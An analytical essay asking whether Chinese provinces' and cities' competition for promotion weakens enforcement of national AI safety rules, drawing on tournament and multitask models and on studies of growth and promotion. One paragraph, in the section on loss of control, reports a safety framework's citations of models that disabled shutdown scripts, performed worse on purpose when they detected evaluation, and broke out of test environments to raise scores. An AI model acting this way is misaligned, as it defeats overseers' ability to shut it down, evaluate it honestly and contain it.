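# Does Competition for Promotion Among Chinese Provinces and Cities Undermine the Enforcement of AI Safety Rules?

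## How Chinese officials are promoted and who enforces AI rules

Provinces and cities carry out most of what China's central government decides. The level of government above them chooses their leaders, and economists have often described these leaders as rivals who win promotion by outperforming one another, chiefly on economic growth. Since 2022 the central government has issued many rules on artificial intelligence (AI). Central agencies write these rules, but provincial and city officials help apply them, and many of these officials are also trying to attract AI companies. If they gain more from a fast-growing AI industry than from a carefully supervised one, their rivalry could weaken enforcement. Researchers have studied this possibility for much longer in pollution control, mine safety and public health.

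### Who appoints whom

China has five levels of government: the centre, provinces, cities, counties and urban districts, and townships. Four municipalities (Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin and Chongqing) rank as provinces. Every province, city and county has two leaders. The Party secretary heads the local committee of the Chinese Communist Party and ranks first. The governor, mayor or county head runs the government and ranks second. Local legislatures formally elect governors and mayors, but the Party picks the candidates.

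Since 1984, each level has managed the leaders one level down. The centre chooses provincial leaders, provincial leaders choose city leaders, and city leaders choose county leaders. But the centre keeps control of the top posts in some large cities, including Shenzhen and Hangzhou. In either case, a mayor's career depends on a small group of superiors, and residents and companies have no direct say.

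Local leaders still hold a great deal of economic power. They grant permits, assign land, arrange loan guarantees and hand out tax breaks and subsidies. VoxChina's *Tournament-Style Political Competition and Local Protectionism* calls this system "regionally decentralized authoritarianism," a term from a 2011 work by Xu. Political power is centralized, while administrative and economic power is spread widely among lower levels of government.

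### How the Party scores its officials

A cadre, in Party usage, is an official whose career the Party manages. Cadre evaluation is the system of scoring them against targets. At the start of the year, a higher level of government gives the level below it a list of targets, each worth a number of points. At the end of the year it scores the results, and the scores go to the Party's organisation department, which handles appointments.

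Some targets matter more than others. Ordinary targets are scored by points, so a mayor can make up for a poor result on one with a good result on another. A binding target commits the government to a result, and officials must answer for missing it. The five-year plans have included binding targets since 2006, at first for things like energy use and major pollutants. Missing a veto target cancels an official's other achievements in the evaluation. Birth control and public order were veto targets in many places for years. Strong growth can therefore offset lax supervision if supervision is an ordinary target, but not if it is a veto target.

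Points are less tightly linked to promotion than this suggests. The political scientist Zuo Cai's study of local leaders' incentives, *地方领导干部激励机制的运作与绩效*, analysed more than 600 local evaluation rules and found no strong connection between meeting targets and either annual ratings or promotion. On Zuo's reading, the target lists mainly communicate superiors' priorities to subordinates. The lists still affected spending, as public welfare's share of local spending grew more where social targets carried more weight. The weights also varied widely between periods, regions and levels of government, so a finding about county leaders in one decade may not hold for provincial leaders in another. Zuo's result suggests that whether AI safety is on the list matters, even if no one has ever lost a promotion over it.

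### The promotion tournament

In 2007 the Peking University economist Zhou Li'an published *中国地方官员的晋升锦标赛模式研究*, the best-known statement of the idea that Chinese officials compete for promotion. Zhou called this competition a promotion tournament. A higher government has the heads of several lower governments compete on a measure it chooses, then promotes the winners. Promotion depends on rank, so a governor whose province grows by 8 per cent does well if neighbouring provinces grow by 6 per cent and badly if they grow by 10.

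Zhou named five conditions for such a contest to work. The higher level of government must control appointments. Both it and the contestants must be able to see and measure the criterion, since a vague one leaves contestants unsure what to aim for and losers unconvinced that they lost. Each contestant's result must be separable from the others' and comparable with them. Contestants must have enough control over their results to make effort worthwhile. They must also find it hard to collude, for instance by all agreeing to work less. Zhou argued that China meets these conditions unusually well because appointments are centralised, provincial governments do similar work, local leaders control land and credit, and the difference in rewards between winning and losing is too large for collusion to last.

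The definition allows for contests over measures other than growth. Zhou counted the Great Leap Forward of the late 1950s as an earlier tournament, in which provinces competed to report implausibly large grain harvests. Economic performance became the measure after 1978, when the Party made development its central task. In principle, Beijing could run a tournament on safety if it could find a numerical measure of safety that officials trusted and could not easily fake.

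Officials competing for promotion are under pressure partly because they must rise one level at a time. An official who fails to rise from county to city cannot compete for the next promotion, and age limits mean that one missed promotion may be the last chance. Zhou cited figures showing that, of 187 provincial Party secretaries and 157 governors who served between 1979 and 2002, 25.9 per cent won promotion and 41.6 per cent left their main posts. For much of that period, dismissed officials also had few prospects outside government, though this has changed as the private sector has grown.

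The pressure for growth also increases at each lower level of government. A governor who needs growth sets up a contest among mayors, who set up another among county heads, and each level tends to announce a higher target than the one above, a habit called target amplification. For example, the national plan for 2006 to 2010 expected growth of 7.5 per cent a year, but the 31 provincial plans averaged 10.1 per cent and ranged from 8.5 to 13. The central planning agency sent an urgent notice asking provinces to slow down.

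Zhou also saw a problem with this system, arguing that local leaders both compete for growth and regulate the firms in their territory, which tempts them to use their regulatory powers to win the competition. In coal mining, for example, some local governments believed that strict safety inspections would reduce output and tax revenue, so they interfered with inspectors, went easy on violators or shielded them outright. Placing inspectors under the agency above them helped less than Beijing hoped, because local leaders could still pressure them. The worry about AI rules applies the same argument to another industry. It assumes that growth wins promotion, which statistical studies dispute.

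### What the AI rules require

China has no single AI law. Central agencies have issued rules for one type of service at a time, on top of general statutes on cybersecurity, data and personal information. The lead regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which began as a regulator of online content. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) traces how it came to lead. Until about 2020, the Ministry of Science and Technology ran AI policy and the CAC played a marginal part. By then, recommendation algorithms were choosing the news for hundreds of millions of people, and Party leaders feared losing control over what the public read. The CAC stepped in, and most of the binding rules still reflect that concern.

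The provisions on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, created a procedure called filing, in which providers submit details of their algorithms to the regulator. The duty to file covers services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capabilities", a broad category that includes forums, blogs and chat rooms. Providers must also let users turn off personalised recommendations. Rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for deepfakes and similar generated media, took effect in January 2023. They require providers to verify users' real identities and to label synthetic content that could confuse the public.

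The interim measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023 and extended the filing requirement to chatbots and image generators. Providers must use lawful training data, keep prohibited content out of the output, handle complaints and, if the service could sway public opinion, pass a security assessment and file before launch. The CAC's first draft had stricter requirements, including that all training data and outputs be true and accurate, a standard no developer could have met. Singer and Sheehan describe how public objections from scholars and private lobbying by companies such as Baidu led the agency to soften the draft. The final version applies only to services open to the public and, according to The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, excludes research and development that the public cannot access. A company that trains a powerful model and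 uses it only in-house therefore has no duty to file under these measures.

Rules on labelling AI-generated content have applied since 1 September 2025. Depending on the context, providers must attach a visible or audible label, a label in the file's metadata, or both. Platforms distributing the content must check for the metadata label and notify users. A mandatory national standard sets out the technical details.

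The rules on human-like companion services are one of three additions from 2026. The CAC issued them with four other agencies in April, and they took effect on 15 July. They cover AI products that simulate a personality and interact with users emotionally. According to *Artificial Intelligence in China*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper, providers must assess how dependent users have become and intervene when they show signs of addiction or extreme emotion. Providers may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors.

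In the spring, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and other departments issued trial measures for AI ethics review. Organisations that develop AI with ethical risks must set up an internal committee to review their projects. Outside experts may also have to review some high-risk work: systems that strongly influence human behaviour, models that can sway public opinion, and highly autonomous systems for settings where a failure could endanger people.

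On 8 May, the CAC, MIIT and the planning agency issued joint guidelines on agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks on their own. The guidelines promote agents at least as much as they restrain them. In them, the agencies identify 19 scenarios for using agents and ask for safety and controllability.

The amended Cybersecurity Law ranks above all of these because it is a statute. Since 1 January 2026, its Article 20 has committed the state to support AI innovation while strengthening ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision. It provides a statutory basis for later rules but places no detailed duties on companies.

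The Chinese government has promised a comprehensive AI law but has given no date for it. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in China* recounts that the State Council, China's cabinet, planned in 2023 to send a draft to the national legislature, and that the legislature listed AI among its projects in 2024 and 2025. No official draft appeared. In May 2026 the State Council again promised to accelerate comprehensive legislation. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the planning agency, repeated the promise and added safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as Caixin reported in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The legislature's standing committee closed its session three days later. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports that the committee adopted laws on cross-border corruption and Antarctic activities, among others, and ratified the agreement to establish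 a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, but it does not list an AI law.

### Loss of control and catastrophic misuse

Almost everything above concerns what AI services show to the public, how they treat users, and whether their data and networks are secure. Beijing has also given higher priority to the risk that AI systems escape human control or help someone cause a disaster, but it relies mainly on guidance to address these dangers.

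The central document is the AI Safety Governance Framework, published by TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which the CAC oversees. The first two versions appeared in 2024 and 2025. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern in the second version about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. TC260 released the third version on 14 September 2026, at the opening of the national cybersecurity week (Xinhua, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026).

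TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) cites industry reports of models that kept working after a shutdown command by altering or disabling the shutdown script. It also cites reports of models that detected they were being evaluated and deliberately performed worse, and of models that broke out of a test environment and entered real outside systems to raise their scores. The framework warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, possibly beyond what people can predict or control. Its principles include keeping AI under human control at all times and working towards shared rules for catastrophic risks, but they also call promoting AI innovation and development the "first priority".

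None of this is binding. Morrison Foerster, a law firm that keeps a running list of Chinese AI rules, classes both the framework and TC260's security guide for agents, issued in July 2026, as non-mandatory standards. The guide advises organisations to give agents as little access as possible, block their exposure to outside networks, and require confirmation before high-risk operations. Testing is at an early stage. In July an MIIT-led research centre began recruiting companies to help build a safety benchmark for large models, as Chen reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026). The benchmark's six dimensions include robustness, value alignment, content safety and privacy.

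Recommended standards are voluntary, but regulators often consult them when judging whether a company has complied. The standard on the basic security of generative AI services, for example, includes guidance on how to file, and a company that ignores it may have its filing delayed. No comparable checkpoint exists for loss of control. The closest is the outside expert review of highly autonomous systems under the ethics measures, and whether a system needs that review depends on where and how its developer intends to use it.

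### Who enforces what

The table sets out the main instruments and the bodies that apply them.

| Instrument | Status | Main concern | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms (2022) | Binding | Content, user choice | Central and provincial CAC offices |
| Deep synthesis (2023) | Binding | Deepfakes, identity checks | CAC offices, with MIIT and the police |
| Generative AI (2023) | Binding | Content, training data | Provincial CAC offices review filings first, the central CAC afterwards |
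| Labelling (2025) | Binding | Telling real from generated content | CAC, MIIT, police and broadcasting regulator, each in its own field |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 (2026) | Statute, general clause | Direction of policy | No specific enforcer |
| Ethics review (2026) | Trial measures | Harm to people, autonomy | Developers' own committees, under MIIT and other ministries |
| Companion services (2026) | Binding | Dependence, minors | CAC with four other agencies |
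| Agent guidelines (2026) | Policy guidance | Wider use, controllability | CAC, MIIT and the planning agency |
| Safety framework 3.0 (2026) | Voluntary | Includes loss of control | No one |

The central CAC leads enforcement. In April 2026 it launched a nationwide campaign against services that skipped filing, left content unlabelled or had weak security review, and in June it opened a platform where the public can report violations. Most penalties come from broader Chinese law, and regulators can also issue warnings, suspend a service or block it. The market regulator handles misleading claims about AI products, and the police handle fraud and other crimes.

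MIIT is responsible for growing the AI industry, but it also writes standards and leads on ethics review. Growth and supervision can therefore conflict within a central ministry, even without competition between provinces.

Published descriptions of the local role are much vaguer. The Legal 500 states in a single sentence that local governments implement national AI policies and supervise AI within their jurisdictions. A provincial cyberspace office takes guidance from the central CAC but belongs to the provincial Party committee, so its director works for a Party secretary whose own record includes the province's growth. City offices answer to city leaders in the same way.

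Those leaders have reasons to want AI companies. Singer and Sheehan write that after the 2017 national AI plan, provinces and cities built research parks and offered subsidies as they competed to become national AI hubs. In 2022, Shanghai and Shenzhen adopted their own AI regulations, which mainly promote the industry.

Central officials write the rules and make the final decision on whether a public model may launch, and they do not compete with each other over regional growth. Provinces have hardly any binding duties on loss of control to neglect, so local rivalry could affect that risk mainly through what governments choose to fund and use. The duties exposed to local rivalry are the routine ones: reviewing filings first, finding services that never filed, and checking labels, companion apps and whether ethics committees do their work. The question is therefore whether provincial and city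 leaders who compete on growth let more violations pass in these duties than they would if their promotion did not depend on growth.

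## What theory predicts when officials compete on growth and safety

Economists developed most of the relevant theory to explain company pay and American pollution rules, and later applied it to Chinese officials. In this theory, whether competition weakens enforcement depends largely on how heavily superiors reward safety and how much of it they can see.

### Promotion by rank

Pi (2017) points out in *An economic analysis of the political promotion system in China* that Zhou Li'an's formal model of the promotion tournament borrows from a theory of company pay. In *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, Lazear and Rosen (1981) wanted to explain why a vice-president's salary might triple on the day of promotion to president, even though the person's skills are much the same as the day before. They argued that the president's salary is a prize that motivates everyone below who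 might win it.

In their model two workers each choose a level of effort, μ (in the paper, an investment in skills). Output is effort plus luck. The worker with the higher output receives the prize W₁ and the other receives W₂, whatever the margin. Each worker keeps adding effort until the cost of a little more equals what it adds to the expected prize:

C′(μ) = (W₁ − W₂) × f(0)

C′(μ) is the cost of a little more effort, and f(0) measures how likely the two workers' luck is to be nearly equal, in which case a little more effort decides the contest. A bigger gap between the prizes raises effort, and more variable luck lowers it. If luck follows a bell curve and its standard deviation doubles, f(0) halves, and the employer has to double the gap to get the same effort. Two identical workers choose the same effort, so luck decides who wins, even though the contest made both work hard.

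If workers do not mind risk, the contest produces as much effort as paying for each unit of output or paying a bonus for beating a fixed standard. Ranking can be cheaper, because the employer needs to know only who did better. Lazear and Rosen noted that sales staff, whose output is easy to count, typically earn commission, while executives compete for promotion. The Party runs a contest when it compares growth rates, while its veto targets are closer to a fixed standard.

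In this model the better performer always wins. Zhou's critics, whom Pi summarises, object that officials with weaker economic results are also promoted and that factional ties matter. Pi therefore uses a contest in which effort improves the odds but doesn't guarantee promotion. An official's chance of promotion is their own effort divided by the total effort of all contestants. Adding rivals raises total effort but lowers each official's effort. With ten contestants, each tries a little over a third as hard as with two. Connections also weaken the incentive to compete, because the more promotion depends on them, the less an extra point of growth improves an official's chances.

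### Why regions are easy to compare

Ranking officials works best when they face similar conditions. *Incentives, Information, and Organizational Form* (Maskin, Qian and Xu, 2000) uses this to explain why Chinese provinces compete and Soviet ministries apparently did not. The Soviet economy consisted of about sixty specialised ministries, such as steel and mining. Since 1958 China's has consisted largely of regions that each produce a similar range of goods. If Hunan grows slowly, Beijing can compare it with neighbouring Hubei, and if Hubei has slowed too, Hunan's governor is probably not to blame. Moscow could learn less about the steel minister's performance by comparing steel with mining, because the two industries faced different conditions.

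Their condition compares how much luck is left in a result after a superior has looked at a rival's result. Regions make better contestants if

Var(ε_A | ε_B) < Var(ε₁ | ε₂)

where ε is luck, A and B are regions, and 1 and 2 are industries. Maskin and his co-authors estimated these quantities from 520 state-owned firms between 1986 and 1991. In 44 of 63 comparisons using provinces, less luck remained for both regions than for both industries, and in none was it the other way round. Six years of data were too few for a formal test.

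They also found that provinces that climbed the growth rankings between 1976 and 1986 tended to gain seats per head on the Party's Central Committee. Zhejiang rose from 17th to 3rd in growth and from 19th to 8th in seats. But Qinghai fell from 9th to 27th in seats while slipping only two places in growth, and seats are only a rough proxy for promotion.

Officials would be much harder to rank on AI safety than on growth. A province with hundreds of AI companies will have more violations than a province with five, however hard its officials work. A low count of recorded violations could mean that companies are careful or that inspectors are idle. Beijing could still rank officials on these numbers, but luck would affect the results more than in a contest on growth, so the incentive to improve safety would be weaker.

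### When one task is easier to measure

In these models, officials are rewarded for a single result, but a mayor has many duties. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discussed a dispute over paying American teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking and teach whatever was on the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that the opponents could be right even if the tests measured basic skills perfectly.

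The result depends on whether the tasks are substitutes, meaning that effort on one makes effort on the other more costly. If nobody can measure the second task, an employer can encourage it only by paying less for the first. In their formula, the best reward for the measured task starts from its value to the employer, B₁, and subtracts

B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂

before an adjustment for risk. B₂ is the value of the unmeasured task, C₁₂ is how much effort on one task raises the cost of effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it. If the tasks help each other, C₁₂ is negative and the employer should reward the measured task more. If the unmeasured task is essential and both draw on the same limited attention, the best contract is a flat wage. This works because the model assumes that people do some work without extra pay.

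Rewarding one measurable task draws effort away from tasks that are harder to measure, which economists call the multitask problem. There is an official figure for growth but none for how carefully a city checks AI companies. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory also suggests putting the measurable tasks in one job and the rest in another. Chinese provinces partly do this, since the cyberspace office reviews filings and does not have to recruit investors, but the provincial Party secretary is responsible for both tasks.

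### A worked illustration

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers, in the spirit of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. An official chooses growth effort g and safety effort s to maximise

b(g + wθs) + as − (g² + s²)/2 − kgs

The parameter b is the stakes of the contest, which in Lazear and Rosen's terms is the gap between the prizes multiplied by f(0). The parameter w is the weight superiors give to safety, θ is the share of safety effort they can see, and a is the official's own concern for safety. The last two terms are the cost of effort, and k, which is below 1, measures how much the tasks compete, for instance because strict inspections slow down the companies that produce growth.

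At the best choice, a little more of either effort brings no net gain. For growth this means b − g − ks = 0, and for safety it means bwθ + a − s − kg = 0. If both efforts are positive, solving the two equations gives

s = [a + b(wθ − k)] / (1 − k²)

Higher stakes raise the reward for visible safety work by wθ for each unit of b. They also lead the official to do more growth work, which makes safety work harder by k for each unit. Higher stakes therefore reduce safety effort only when wθ is below k. The table uses k = 0.5 and a = 0.6.

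| Visible reward for safety (wθ) | Stakes (b) | Growth effort | Safety effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 1.73 | 0.53 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 1.20 | 1.60 |

Doubling the stakes cuts safety effort by a fifth in the low-reward case and raises it by a third in the high-reward case. An official who already gets enough credit for safety puts more effort into it when the contest becomes fiercer.

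Whether competition harms safety also depends on what it is compared with. If b is 1 and Beijing stops rewarding growth but still rewards safety, safety effort rises from 0.67 to 1.0 in the low-reward case and from 1.2 to 1.4 in the high-reward case. So growth competition reduces safety effort whenever the tasks compete, even where higher stakes overall would increase it. But if Beijing abolishes the whole contest, only the official's own concern for safety remains. Safety effort then falls to 0.6, lower than in either case with the contest.

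Duties under the AI rules differ in both θ and k. Anyone who opens an app can see when a visible label is missing, and adding one costs the company little. The central CAC reviews every filing after the province does, so it might catch a careless provincial review. Hardly anyone outside a company can tell whether its ethics committee does real work. The same official could reasonably enforce the rules selectively, strictly for labels and loosely for ethics review.

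The formula leaves out veto targets, which officials must meet to be promoted, however well they perform otherwise. If safety were a veto target, a larger reward for promotion would give officials more reason to prevent safety failures. That holds only if superiors find out about failures, and officials would also have a strong reason to hide them.

### Faking safety

Now let the official also report m units of safety that never happened, at a cost of cm²/2. A higher c might mean better audits or harsher punishment. Superiors cannot tell false safety from real, so each false unit earns bw. The official fakes until the cost of one more unit equals that reward, which gives

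m = bw/c

Faking therefore grows with both the stakes and the weight on safety. Suppose w = 0.8, θ = 0.5 and c = 2, so that wθ is 0.4, as in the low-reward case. Doubling b from 1 to 2 doubles faking from 0.4 to 0.8. Superiors in Beijing see θs + m, which rises from 0.73 to 1.07, so safety would appear to improve even though real safety effort falls from 0.67 to 0.53.

Beijing could raise wθ from 0.4 to 0.8 by doubling either the weight on safety, w, or the share of safety work that superiors can see, θ. Both would increase real effort by the same amount, but doubling the weight would also double faking, while doubling the visible share would leave it unchanged. If the extra inspections also made lies easier to catch, c would rise and faking would fall. Adding AI safety to the evaluation list without a new way of checking it would therefore produce more real work and more false reports.

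Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving pupils the answers to a state test to improve her rating. Researchers have looked for similar manipulation in China's growth and pollution figures.

### Companies that can move

Local governments may also relax rules to attract or keep companies, even when their officials are not seeking promotion. A mayor who retires next year may still want the tax revenue. Conversely, a mayor seeking promotion may go easy on a coal mine even though it cannot move.

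*Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions* (Oates and Schwab, 1988) models communities that compete for investment because it raises local wages. Each community chooses a tax on capital and an environmental standard. If its residents are all workers with the same interests and decide by majority vote, they set the tax at zero and choose the standard that is best for society as a whole. A lower standard would raise their wages, but by less than the lost clean air is worth to them. This result does not hold if residents' interests differ or if the community taxes capital.

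Oates (2001), in *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism*, notes that such models also assume each jurisdiction is too small to affect the national capital market, does not act strategically towards its neighbours, and can charge residents and firms for the services each uses. They also assume that pollution stays where it is produced. If a local government can tax only capital, it loses revenue whenever a firm leaves, so it can use lax standards to protect its budget.

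These assumptions fit Chinese AI badly. Residents do not choose the mayor, so a mayor can sacrifice their safety with few personal consequences. Cities that want to become national AI hubs have reason to watch what their rivals offer. A chatbot registered in one city can harm users across the country, so the host city keeps the jobs but bears only a small part of the damage. Oates regards spillovers like this as a common reason for central intervention.

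Beijing already writes the rules and makes the final decision on public models, so a race to the bottom is most plausible in the routine duties left to local offices, where a city can enforce the national standard weakly even though it cannot lower it.

Evidence from the United States is mixed. Oates reasoned that if states were racing to the bottom, pollution would worsen until the federal government stepped in, and states would then do no more than the federal minimum. But particulate emissions had been falling since the late 1940s, long before the main federal law of 1970, and some states regulate pesticides more strictly than federal rules require. Oates also reviews a study by Fredriksson and Millimet, covering 1977 to 1994, that if anything suggests a race to the top. A state's spending on pollution control rose when neighbouring states became stricter, but lax neighbours had no effect.

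Konisky and Woods, in *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, reached the opposite conclusion about enforcement. They tracked state enforcement of federal rules on surface mining and air pollution over 35 years, and found that states reacted to one another in the asymmetric way that a race to the bottom implies. Their study is the closer parallel to China's AI rules because in both cases the central government writes the standard and lower levels of government enforce it, although American governors, unlike Chinese local leaders, must answer to voters.

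### Why pressure grows at lower levels

The models above treat the stakes as given, but pressure grows at each lower level of government because each level tends to set a higher growth target than the one above it, a pattern called target amplification. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) found in *Target Setting in Tournaments* that city growth targets were typically 2 to 3 percentage points higher than provincial ones.

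Li and colleagues explain the pattern with a contest like Pi's, in which better growth improves the odds of promotion. They assume that a higher target makes promotion more sensitive to growth. A governor can therefore get more effort out of mayors by raising the target, but if it is too high, the effort needed to compete outweighs the chance of promotion and some mayors stop trying. The best target for the governor is the highest one at which all the mayors still compete.

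That limit depends on the number of contestants. With N contestants, the superior sets the target so that a 1 per cent increase in growth raises an official's score by 2N/(N − 1) per cent. This is 2.07 per cent for 31 provinces and about 2.2 per cent for the ten or so cities in an average province. An official with fewer rivals has a better chance of winning and so will put up with more pressure. If every level promotes by the same rule, targets rise from one level down to the next exactly when the number of contestants falls. The number does fall in China, where an average city has only eight or nine counties.

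There is some evidence for this explanation. Li and colleagues counted the economically important cities in each province, defined as the fewest that together produce 70 per cent of its output. Each additional one lowered the province's five-year growth target by about 0.13 points. A simple count of all cities had a much smaller effect, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Li and colleagues also considered whether mayors announce high targets to show loyalty, but found that a mayor's own target did not improve the chance of promotion.

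Beijing can reduce the pressure. In 2012 every province set an annual growth target above the national one. By 2016, after Xi Jinping had called for slower growth and more attention to risk, the share that did so had fallen to 84 per cent.

Amplification is worse for safety than a general rise in the stakes, because a higher growth target increases the reward for growth alone. In the illustration's high-reward case with b at 1, raising only the reward for growth by a fifth lowers safety effort from 1.2 to 1.07, whereas doubling both rewards would raise it. Li and colleagues mention environmental damage and neglected social services as side effects of growth targets. If the theory is right, city and county offices should neglect AI duties more than provincial offices do, unless their superiors amplify safety targets as well.

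### What each mechanism would look like in the records

| Mechanism | Expected sign | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Effort moves from safety to growth | Officials with a real chance of promotion neglect the duties that superiors cannot easily see | Officials past the age limit for promotion are just as lax |
| Faking | Reported safety improves while independent measures do not, most of all where safety carries more weight | Reports and independent measures move together |
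| Race to the bottom | A city relaxes enforcement after a rival does, mainly for companies that could leave | Enforcement does not respond to rivals, or companies that cannot move get the same leniency |
| Race to the top | A city tightens enforcement after a rival does | Cities ignore stricter rivals |
| Target amplification | Enforcement weakens at each lower level, and improves after Beijing plays down growth | City offices are as strict as provincial ones when targets are high |

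Lax enforcement alone would not be enough evidence for any of these mechanisms, because a cyberspace office with too few trained inspectors would miss violations whatever its leaders wanted. A test has to compare officials with similar staff but different promotion prospects, or visible and hidden duties in the same office. Researchers have made such comparisons for pollution control.

The number of penalties is a poor measure for any of these tests, because it rises both when inspectors work harder and when companies behave worse. A local government that hides violations will also report few penalties. User complaints, incidents reported in the press and inspections by central teams are harder for a mayor to control.

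## Statistical tests of whether growth wins promotion

Competition for promotion can turn local leaders against AI rules only if growth helps their careers. Researchers have tested this for about thirty years, usually by checking whether leaders of faster-growing regions are promoted more often. The evidence that they are is weakest for provincial leaders, mixed for city leaders and strongest for county leaders. But under the AI rules, most of the local work falls to provincial and city offices.

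### Provincial leaders

Most later work tries to confirm or overturn *Political turnover and economic performance* (Li and Zhou, 2005). Zhou Li'an set out the tournament theory two years later. Li and Zhou followed the top leaders of China's provinces from 1979 to 1995 and recorded whether they won promotion, stayed at the same level or left high office. Their model gives each leader a hidden score that depends on growth, age, education, time in office and experience in the central government. A leader wins promotion if the score passes an upper threshold and leaves office if it falls below a lower one.

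Faster growth raised the likelihood of promotion and reduced the likelihood of losing office. *Meritocracy or Patronage?* (Su and Tao 2024) rejects this finding but describes the estimated effects as substantial. The method uses a single coefficient for growth to explain both promotion and loss of office, so it cannot easily separate a reward for fast growth from a punishment for slow growth. The difference matters because a governor who fears only the bottom of the rankings has little reason to sacrifice safety for an extra point of growth once the province is growing at a respectable rate.

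Chen, Li and Zhou extended the data to 2002, compared leaders with their neighbours and predecessors, and again found that growth helped leaders win promotion. In 2010 Tao and colleagues re-examined the provincial records for 1979 to 2002, corrected what they saw as errors in the data, and found that growth had no effect on promotion.

In 2012 the political scientists Shih, Adolph and Liu studied how officials ranked within the Party's Central Committee from 1982 to 2002. Top leaders largely control the ranking, though votes formally decide it. Personal ties often predicted an official's rank, but growth and tax revenue did not. In 2002, five years after Deng Xiaoping's death, members with ties to him ranked 14 percentile points above the average member, while members with ties to the departing leader, Jiang Zemin, had no advantage. Rank in the Central Committee is only an indirect guide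 to who wins promotion from a province.

Connections and performance may also work together. Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim (2015) found that growth helped provincial leaders win promotion between 1993 and 2009, but only if they had a tie to a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest decision-making body. Ties alone did not help. If so, the top leader can get both competence and loyalty by having loyal officials compete for promotion, but only leaders with ties would be under pressure to deliver growth. Su and Tao say that no other study has reproduced the combined effect.

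Su and Tao's own test covers every provincial Party secretary and governor from 1978 to 2020. They measured each province's growth relative to that of other provinces and averaged it over the leader's time in office. This relative growth had no statistically significant effect on promotion, and the estimate was negative. Having once worked with the dominant leader of the day (Deng, Jiang, Hu Jintao or Xi Jinping) raised the chance of promotion by about 7 percentage points, compared with an average chance of around 10 per cent a year. Sharing a birthplace or university with that leader made no difference.

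They also compared the same officials before and after Hu succeeded Jiang. Officials who had worked with Jiang lost their tie to the top leader, while their talent and ambition presumably stayed the same. Ties again mattered for promotion, and growth did not. Tao is a long-standing critic who also led the 2010 reanalysis, but this test covers more than twice as many years as Li and Zhou's.

### Cities and counties

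Cities offer many more cases. Yao and Zhang (2015), in *Subnational Leaders and Economic Growth*, studied 2,138 Party secretaries and mayors in 312 cities between 1994 and 2010. They wanted to separate a leader's contribution from the city's own advantages, which they could do because 321 of these leaders served in more than one city. Their model divides a city's growth in a given year into several parts:

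growth = leader + city + year + other measured factors + chance

If growth improves in each city that a mayor moves to, the model attributes the improvement to the mayor. Yao and Zhang found that leaders who contributed more to growth were not more likely to be promoted on average, but that among older leaders they were. With the dividing line at age 51, the most effective older leader was 29.1 percentage points more likely to be promoted than the least effective. The gap was 18.4 points with the line at 50, and 15.1 points and no longer statistically significant with the line at 52. An effect that changes this much with the dividing line could be a coincidence. Leaders also stayed in a city for only 3.74 years on average, which leaves little data for estimating each one's contribution.

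*Incentive or Selection?* reports that, in 335 cities between 1999 and 2009, leaders whose cities grew faster than others were significantly more likely to be promoted.

In *Essays in Chinese political economy*, Wiebe found no link between growth and promotion in city data, then re-ran five published studies to find out why they had found one. Their positive results depended on data errors or particular modelling choices, and the results disappeared when Wiebe made reasonable changes. The re-run studies included Yao and Zhang's study and the work on growth targets by Li and colleagues. Li and colleagues' explanation of target amplification is therefore less secure, because it relies on this link.

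Growth seems to matter more for promotion at lower levels of government. Landry, Lü and Duan (2018) compared three levels over the same years and found that good economic results helped county leaders' chances of promotion but hurt those of provincial Party secretaries. Chen and Kung (2016) and Zeng and Wong (2021) also found that growth helped county leaders, and Wiebe found some evidence of this too. One possible reason is that superiors worry less about the loyalty of a county head, who can't threaten the country's ruler politically as a provincial leader can.

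| Study | Leaders | Years | Effect of growth on promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Zhou | Provincial | 1979–1995 | Positive |
| Tao and colleagues | Provincial | 1979–2002 | None found |
| Jia, Kudamatsu and Seim | Provincial | 1993–2009 | Positive for connected leaders only |
| Su and Tao | Provincial | 1978–2020 | None found |
| Landry, Lü and Duan | Provincial, city, county | 1999–2007 | Positive in counties, negative for provincial secretaries |
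| Yao and Zhang | City | 1998–2010 | Positive for older leaders only |
| *Incentive or Selection?* | City | 1999–2009 | Positive |
| Zeng and Wong | City, county | 1997–2016 | Positive |
| Chen and Kung | County secretaries | 1999–2008 | Positive |

Superiors may also promote officials for good reported results that don't reflect their actual performance. *The Limits of Meritocracy* studies mayors' enforcement of the one-child policy. Mayors who reported better results were more likely to win promotion, but a measure of enforcement that they could not manipulate did not predict promotion. The paper attributes this to superiors who wanted to promote good performers but underestimated how unreliable the reports were. Provinces that reported their own AI safety results could mislead Beijing in the same way.

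### Why the records are hard to read

Provincial promotions are rare. In Su and Tao's data, 10.7 per cent of leaders won promotion in an average year, or roughly 280 promotions in 43 years. Even if every year of every leader's career counted as independent evidence, the margin of error on the effect of one standard deviation of growth would be about 1.2 percentage points either way. An effect that raised the chance of promotion from 10.7 to 11.5 per cent would probably go undetected, although one large enough to dominate a governor's decisions should be detectable.

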